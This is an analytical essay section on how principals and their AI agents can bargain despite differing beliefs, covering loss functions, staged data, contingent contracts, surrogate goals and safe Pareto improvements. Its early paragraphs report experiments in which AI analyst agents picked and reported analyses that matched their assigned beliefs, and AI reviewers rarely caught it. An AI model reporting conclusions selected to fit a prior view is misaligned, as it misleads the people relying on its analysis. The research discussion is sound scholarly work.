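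Principals who agree on a loss function but leave the rest of the analysis to their agents may still get different answers. Several experiments have given AI agents the same data and the same question.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents estimate trends in the same stock market data. For trading volume, the choice between measuring it in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation in the estimates. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year across all agents, but at most 0.25 points among agents that had made the same choice. Principals could remove that disagreement with one line in their agreement, if they knew which choice to specify. For a question about market efficiency, the most important choice explained only 17% of the variation. Different models also had stable preferences for particular measures, and having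 the agents review each other's work hardly reduced the spread.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses of the same data and reported one. The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched their initial beliefs, and the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Similar gaps appeared when Miao et al. specified in advance exactly what quantity to estimate. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, so a principal checking its rival's analysis would often find nothing to object to.

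Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that beliefs alone had only a modest effect, while telling agents to look for supporting evidence had a much larger one. Their result may differ from that of Miao and colleagues because the latter had their agents search through many analyses, and the gap between the two sides was near zero in the first round and grew as they searched. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team and let them depart from it where they saw good reason, the agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. This suggests that the principals should agree on the whole analysis, preferably as a program that both agents can run.

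They should also agree on the loss function before they see the data. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies people who adopt whichever proposed model best explains past events. Suppose 5 of 20 threateners were committed, and the Threatener's principal notices that only those five made their threats in writing, as the present Threatener did. A model in which only written threats are real fits the record perfectly and gives a credence of 1 that the present Threatener is committed. The Target's principal may notice that only those five were larger than the present Threatener. A model in which only larger agents commit fits equally well and gives a credence of 0. The true model, in which every threatener has a 25% chance of being committed, fits worse than either. The paper finds that this kind of competition tends to neutralise the data.

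Fixing the models in advance helps, but Aina's *Tailored Stories* shows that a persuader can still have a lot of influence without knowing what the data will show. For example, given the two models with credences of 0.02 and 0.55, log loss selects the higher credence whenever more than 19% of past threateners were committed. A Threatener's principal that got this list adopted would therefore make the Target give in even when the share of committed threateners was far below the 50% that its threshold should require.

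The principals also have to decide how much weight to give each past case. In the example with large and small threats, counting each small threat four times would reduce the squared-loss credence from 0.56 to 0.49, and the Target would refuse. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, studied such weights in simulations. In most cases, increasing a weight moved the final estimate steadily in one direction, so a principal could easily tell which weights to argue for. The most accurate setting often gave some of the data no weight at all. This is also true in the threat example, because using only the large threats would give the observed rate of 0.6.

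### When models fit equally well

Some models, such as the fairness and reputation models of the Responder in the ultimatum game, make identical predictions about all the available data. The principals then need a rule for breaking ties between them.

The principals could pick the model that leads to the smallest loss if it is wrong. In the last round of that game, the Proposer loses 0.1 by wrongly assuming fairness and 0.85 by wrongly assuming reputation. They would therefore pick the fairness model, which would prevent a refusal but would also give the Responder the larger offer every time. They could instead average the models' predictions, but they would have to choose the weights, which amount to a prior over models.

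Choosing the single best-fitting model also causes a problem when two models nearly tie, because a small change in the record can change which one is chosen. If the only candidates are 0.4 and 0.6, a record of 9 in 20 gives 0.4 and a record of 11 in 20 gives 0.6. Averaging the two models, starting from equal weights and updating by Bayes' rule, gives 0.46 and 0.54. With averaging, small errors in the record matter less, and the parties have less reason to tamper with it.

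### Protection against false or staged data

Staged threats can have a larger effect when the principals allow only a few models. If 3 of 20 threateners were committed and the only candidate credences are 0.02 and 0.55, then 0.02 has the lower log loss. Adding one staged commitment raises the count to 4 of 21, and 0.55 then has the lower log loss. If the credence could take any value, the same staged case would raise it only from 0.15 to 0.19.

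When the parties themselves supply the data, the loss function affects whether they can gain by lying. Suppose five parties estimate a quantity at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and each wants the final figure to be close to its own estimate. Squared loss gives the mean, 0.44, which the party with the highest estimate can raise to 0.5 by reporting 1. Absolute loss gives the median, 0.4, which doesn't change if that party reports 1. More generally, Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia prove in *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning* that no group of parties can all gain by lying under absolute loss if each party supplies one data point and the set of models is convex (any average of two allowed models is also allowed). Losses that grow faster than the error, such as squared loss, generally don't guarantee this.

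Protecting against dishonest reports can reduce accuracy. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2020) show that any linear regression method that makes honesty each party's best policy will, in some cases, have at least twice the smallest possible squared error. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) finds that adding some randomness can help.

These results don't carry over well to threats. They assume that each party wants the fit to be accurate for its own data, whereas a Threatener wants the Target's credence to be as high as possible. If the party with an estimate of 0.2 wanted only a high figure, it could report 1 and move the median from 0.4 to 0.6. Absolute loss also turned a record of 5 in 20 into a credence of 0, so the principals could use it to combine numerical estimates but not to fit a credence to yes-or-no outcomes. A staged threat is also a real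 event, so no test of honest reporting would exclude it.

### Whether principals would bargain over the loss function

A principal that can foresee the effects of a loss function has a reason to bargain over it. Take the record of 5 in 20 and the two candidates again, and suppose that a quarter of Threateners really are Commitment types and that bluffing is free. The average payoffs are:

| Loss function | Target | Threatener | Average of the two roles |
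|---|---|---|---|
| Both use squared loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both use log loss | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| No agreement: the Target uses squared loss and the Threatener uses log loss | −2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

A principal that knows it will be the Target wants squared loss, and would rather have no agreement than log loss. A principal that knows it will be the Threatener wants log loss, but would accept squared loss to avoid carrying out threats.

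If each principal is equally likely to be in either role, both rules are worth 0 on average, and either is better than no agreement. The principals could choose between them by tossing a coin. So agreeing early helps, as it does with other standards. But a principal that expects to be the Target in more than about 69% of encounters would still prefer no agreement to log loss, and powerful developers may have a good idea of which role their agents will usually play.

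The principals might look for a neutral way to choose the rule. Waghmare and Ziegel describe an argument by Andreas Buja and colleagues that a scoring rule should reflect how bad each kind of error is. Giving in to a bluff leaves the Target 5 worse off than refusing it, and refusing a real threat leaves it 5 worse off than giving in. A rule suited to these losses would give the most weight to errors near 0.5. But the 0.5 threshold changes with the size of the demand and the harm, and a Threatener has different losses. The principals would have to decide whose losses the rule should reflect, which is another way of bargaining over the result.

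### When to use the procedure

Clifton leaves open how an agent should decide, in a particular encounter, whether to use a procedure for setting a common prior. He tentatively suggests that the decision might depend on higher-order priors, meaning an agent's credences about the other agent's credences. A Threatener that thought it was likely enough to misjudge the Target might prefer to agree on a common credence first.

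In the earlier example, the unsure Threatener thinks the Target's credence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7, so it expects to gain 0.8 by committing. Let $r$ be the chance that the procedure gives a credence above 0.5. If both agents follow the result, the Threatener makes a threat only when it will succeed, so it expects to gain $5r$ and prefers the procedure if $r$ is above 0.16. A Target with a credence of 0.3 expects to lose 3 by refusing a threat, or $5r$ by using the procedure, so it agrees if $r$ is below 0.6. Both agents therefore want to use the procedure if $r$ is between 0.16 and 0.6.

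However, if the data, the models and the loss function are public, each agent can calculate the result before deciding whether to accept the procedure. If the result is above 0.5, this Target declines, because it would rather refuse the threat than pay 5. If the result is below 0.5, the Threatener declines, because it would rather take its chances than get nothing. The agents therefore have to commit to the procedure before either can calculate the result, or the principals have to specify in advance which encounters require it, such as any threat of harm above a certain size.

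Even agents that decide whether to use the procedure before they know its result need similar expectations about that result. If the Threatener puts $r$ at 0.1, or the Target puts it at 0.7, one of them will decline. Different priors can therefore prevent the agents from using the procedure that would give them a common prior.

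## Agreements that do not require shared credences

Agents that can't agree on a credence, or on a procedure for finding one, may still be able to make a deal, because each only has to prefer the deal to no deal on its own credences. Disagreement can even help, because two agents with different credences can make a bet that both expect to gain from. Other proposals are meant to reduce the harm when bargaining does fail.

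### Payments that depend on the disputed event

Suppose a company wants to sell a drug that is awaiting approval. The drug would be worth 100 to the buyer and 70 to the seller if approved, and nothing to either if rejected. The seller's credence in approval is 0.8 and the buyer's is 0.3. The seller expects 56 from keeping the drug, but the buyer will pay at most 30, so no fixed price suits both.

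They can agree instead that the buyer will pay 85 if the regulator approves the drug and nothing if it doesn't. The seller expects to receive 68 and the buyer expects to gain 4.5. If the regulator approves, each ends up 15 better off than without the sale, and if not, neither loses anything. They no longer need to agree on the chance of approval, because the price doesn't depend on that chance.

They could go further and bet. If the buyer pays 90 on approval and the seller pays 10 on rejection, the seller expects 70 and the buyer is sure of 10. Both prefer this to the first contract, but only because they disagree. Compared with that contract, the seller gains 5 on approval and loses 10 on rejection. The buyer has no reason to work for approval, since it gets 10 either way.

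Both contracts still require the parties to agree on what counts as approval and on who will make the loser pay. Bets also work better when the parties differ in their priors than when they differ in private information. In the threat game, a Target that bet on whether the Threatener had bound itself would be betting against an agent that already knows.

### High-low contracts

A high-low contract sets a minimum and a maximum for what a defendant will pay after a trial, whatever the court awards. *Trial and Settlement* (Prescott, Spier and Yoon, 2014) describes a case in which a truck hit the pickup Delbert Sanders was driving and injured him. Sanders demanded $1.3 million and the other side offered $500,000. Before the verdict, the parties agreed on limits of $300,000 and $1.5 million. The jury awarded $5.25 million, so Sanders received $1.5 million.

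In their model, two optimistic parties want to bet on the verdict but at least one dislikes risk. Let $p_p$ and $p_d$ be the plaintiff's and defendant's credences in a high award, and let $a_p$ and $a_d$ measure their risk aversion. The best difference between the high payment $s_H$ and the low payment $s_L$ is

$$s_H - s_L = \frac{1}{a_p + a_d}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_p/(1-p_p)}{p_d/(1-p_d)}\right)$$

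The fraction inside the logarithm is the plaintiff's odds divided by the defendant's. If the parties agree on the odds, the fraction is 1 and the difference is zero, as in an ordinary settlement. The parties want to leave more to the court when they disagree more, and less when they are more averse to risk.

Suppose the earlier lawsuit has 1,000 at stake, with the same credences of 0.7 and 0.4 and costs of 10 each. The defendant is an insurer that doesn't mind risk, and the plaintiff's risk aversion is 0.002. The plaintiff then values its chance of winning 1,000 as much as 465 for sure. After costs, it wants at least 455 to settle and the defendant will pay at most 410, so they go to court. The formula gives a difference of about 626 between the limits. With limits of 150 and 750, which are 600 apart, the plaintiff values the trial at 486 instead of 465, and the defendant expects to pay 390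 instead of 400.

The contract makes a trial less risky, but the parties still pay for the trial, and the contract can even cause one. If the plaintiff's risk aversion were 0.0025, the parties could settle for about 405 without the contract. With limits of 150 and 650, the plaintiff would value the trial at 417 after costs and the defendant would expect to pay 360, so both would rather go to court than settle, even though the trial would cost them 20 in total.

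Prescott and colleagues also examined disputed claims that a large American insurer closed between 2004 and early 2009. They found 246 high-low contracts, with an average minimum of about $44,000 and an average maximum of about $161,000. The parties later settled completely in 60% of these cases. When a court or arbitrator decided the case, the payment fell between the limits 68% of the time. The contracts were used in the kinds of cases the model predicts, but this support is only indirect because the researchers couldn't observe what the parties believed or how much they disliked risk.

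*A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement* (Prescott and Spier, 2016) describes settlement as a range of possible agreements, including partial ones that do not end the dispute. These partial agreements depend on a court that both sides will obey. Two countries could agree that the winner of a war would take no more than three quarters of a territory, but no one could stop the winner from taking all of it.

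### A shared agent that settles bets

Principals that build one agent together can bet on their differing beliefs by making its behaviour depend on whose predictions prove more accurate. Harsanyi had shown that if the principals share a prior, the agent should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proved that when their priors differ, the agent should instead give more weight over time to the principal whose prior better predicts the agent's observations. Otherwise its policy is not Pareto-optimal, meaning that another policy would look better to one principal without looking worse to the other.

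*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

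To derive this policy, let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the starting weights and $a_o$ the robot's action after it sees colour $o$. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum of what each principal expects by its own credences:

$$\sum_o \Big[ w_A P_A(o)\,U_A(a_o) + w_B P_B(o)\,U_B(a_o) \Big]$$

The robot can choose its action for each colour separately, so after seeing $o$ it should weight the two utilities in the ratio

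$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} \times \frac{P_A(o)}{P_B(o)}$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule in odds, but it updates how much each person's interests count instead of how likely a hypothesis is. With equal starting weights, a red cake makes the ratio 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. Fixed weights cannot produce this policy, because the robot always splits the cake if Alice's share of the weight is between a third and two thirds, and always favours the same person beyond those limits.

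Small disagreements may not be worth betting on. The robot gives Alice the whole cake only if the ratio is above 2 to 1, and credences of 0.6 and 0.4 give a ratio of 1.5. But if a new cake arrived every day and neither principal changed its mind about the chance of red, two red cakes in a row would raise the ratio to 2.25. A long run of red cakes would leave Bob with almost no influence.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell) tested such an agent on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves would always work. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed a fifth of its moves would slip. In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplied the first principal's relative weight by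 1/0.8, so eight successes raised it about sixfold. In a slippery world, the first move slipped. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero permanently.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each step. Its expectations fell sharply once the agent turned away from that principal's goal, or immediately after the slip. They worry that the principal would then be tempted to end the cooperation. The principals therefore have to make the arrangement hard to leave before either knows who will lose.

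The principals also have to agree on the starting weights, because even a policy that gives everything to Alice is Pareto-optimal. Critch notes that the theorem ignores what each principal could get without a deal. The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's priors and have already learned what they can from each other's views. If they report their own priors, they may lie. Suppose Alice claims a credence of 0.5 in red instead of 0.9. The robot still gives her a red cake, but it now splits a green one, because Bob's credence in green is only 1.8 times the one she reported. Alice's expected utility rises from 27 to 29, and Bob's falls from 27 to 18, which is less than he would get from always splitting the cake.

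### Whether agreement on contradictory beliefs counts

Alice and Bob each expect to get 27 from the robot's bet, but together they will get only 30, whereas splitting the cake would have given them 40. Philosophers and economists have asked why anyone should respect such an agreement.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for incompatible reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some want it because they dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while the others love the old way of life and expect it to survive. Mongin argues that an outside observer can't treat the shared preference as a reason to build the bridge, because preferences count only through the reasons behind them, and here those reasons conflict. He concludes only that unanimity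 hasn't shown the bridge to be a good idea, not that it is a bad one. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. This is mutual optimism again, and by the same standard, the fact that both parties to the lawsuit prefer a trial isn't a reason to hold one.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test for agreements between people with different credences. An agreement passes if everyone it affects prefers it given their own credences, and if there is some single credence at which they would all prefer it. If two people bet a dollar each on the price of oil, the bet fails, because no single credence makes both expect to gain. A deal to fund a start-up passes, even if the founder puts its chance of success at 0.9 and the investor at 0.3. The founder wants to share the risk, and both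 would accept the deal at a credence of 0.9.

Whether an agreement passes the test depends on the alternative. The first drug contract passes when the alternative is no sale, and replacing a war with an accurate simulation passes when the alternative is the war, because both avoid a real loss whatever the chances are. The high-low contract passes when the alternative is an unlimited trial, since both parties would want the limits even at a shared credence of 0.7. It fails when the alternative is a settlement, because parties with the same credence would rather save the cost of the trial. The robot's bet fails when the alternative is splitting the cake. But if Alice and Bob would otherwise build competing robots and get 5 each, the bet passes, because each would expect 15 from it at a shared credence of 0.5.

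Critch wanted to make a shared system attractive enough that rivals wouldn't race to build separate ones. If the principals will share a system only if they can bet on their disagreement, an observer has good reason to welcome the bet, even though the principals can't both be right. If they would have shared anyway, the bet only adds risk.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that credences differ from tastes because people ask experts about probabilities and criticise each other's estimates, which would make little sense for tastes. This is their answer to anyone who objects that trading on different credences is no different from swapping an apple for a banana. Gilboa and Samuelson later argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the earlier test may be too narrow for agents that aren't Bayesian, which could include many AI systems.

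Mongin also shows that people can agree on a credence and still mislead an observer. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, look at it, and put it back. Neither sees the other's ball. Each says there is a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. An observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly two, which is even.

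### Surrogate goals

Bets depend on the agents reaching a deal. A surrogate goal is meant to help when they don't. Clifton's agenda describes a Target that appoints a representative, which treats harm to something worthless as if it were as bad as the harm the Target really fears. The Threatener can then threaten the worthless thing instead, at slightly less risk to itself. The payoffs are:

| | Threat to the true goal | Threat to the surrogate goal | No threat |
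|---|---|---|---|
| Representative gives in | Target −5, Threatener 5 | Target −5, Threatener 5 | 0 each |
| Representative refuses | Target −10, Threatener −2 | Target 0, Threatener −1.9 | 0 each |

The representative counts a carried-out threat to the surrogate goal as −10, so it should give in as often as before. The Threatener gets the same payoff from either threat if the representative gives in, and 0.1 more from threatening the surrogate if the representative refuses, so the Threatener should always threaten the surrogate. The unsure Threatener from the threat game, which sees a 40% chance that the Target will give in, expects 0.8 from threatening the true goal and 0.86 from threatening the surrogate. If its estimate is right, the Target's average loss falls from 8 to 2. The Threatener can still misjudge the Target's credence, but the mistake no longer hurts the Target.

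The agents therefore don't need to agree on whether the threat is real. But the Threatener has to believe that the representative takes both kinds of threat equally seriously, and even a small doubt can change its choice. If it thought that threats to the surrogate would succeed 39% of the time instead of 40%, it would expect a payoff of only 0.79 from them and go back to threatening the true goal. The Threatener has reason to suspect that the representative takes surrogate threats less seriously, because the Target loses 5 if its representative gives in to one and nothing if it refuses.

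If the Threatener lost less when the representative refused, it could have more doubt that its threats would succeed and still prefer the surrogate. With a loss of only 1, it would still prefer the surrogate at a success rate of 31%. But it would then benefit from threatening any Target with more than a one in six chance of giving in, instead of two in seven, so there would be more threats.

Clifton adds that AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify, so a representative may have to demonstrate its goals through its actions. A cryptographic proof might reveal the surrogate goal without revealing how the representative would respond to a threat. The Target might also be tempted to protect its surrogate goal with another surrogate, and so on. Each would have to be slightly easier to threaten than the last, so the Target could end up giving away much more than it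 would with one surrogate.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general version of this idea, called a safe Pareto improvement, for principals that delegate a game to agents. It changes the agents' instructions so that every principal is sure to do at least as well as under the original ones. The principals don't need to know how likely any outcome is, so differences in their credences about the game don't matter.

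In the earlier game of Chicken, an agent gets 3 by standing firm against one that yields, 1 by yielding to one that stands firm, 2 if both yield and −8 if they clash. Suppose the principals arrange to replace any clash with a harmless substitute worth 0 to each, and the agents still choose as if a clash were worth −8. Every outcome is then at least as good for both principals as before. If all four outcomes are equally likely, each principal's average payoff rises from −0.5 to 1.5.

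The improvement is safe only if the agents choose as they did before. If they respond to the milder penalty instead, removing the harm from a clash can leave both principals worse off. In one equilibrium of the original game, each agent stands firm at random 10% of the time and expects a payoff of 1.9. In the corresponding equilibrium with the milder penalty, each stands firm half the time and expects only 1.5.

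The principals also have to agree on the substitute, and each would prefer one in which the other's agent yields. Choosing a substitute is therefore another bargaining problem, and different expectations about it could again lead to failure.

Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé partly solved this problem in 2024. In their model, each principal has credences about what the other will do and maximises its expected payoff. The principals submit programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate a bad outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither principal can do better without the other doing worse. Under certain conditions, each principal prefers to let its program renegotiate at least until the principal gets the lowest payoff it would receive in any efficient outcome. In this game of Chicken, that would guarantee each principal a payoff of at least 1 without requiring them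 to agree on a particular outcome to replace the bad one.

The principals' credences don't have to match or be accurate, but they do have to meet some conditions. Roughly, a principal must not expect the other program to bargain harder because its own program is willing to renegotiate. A principal that expects this may refuse to renegotiate, even if that expectation is wrong.
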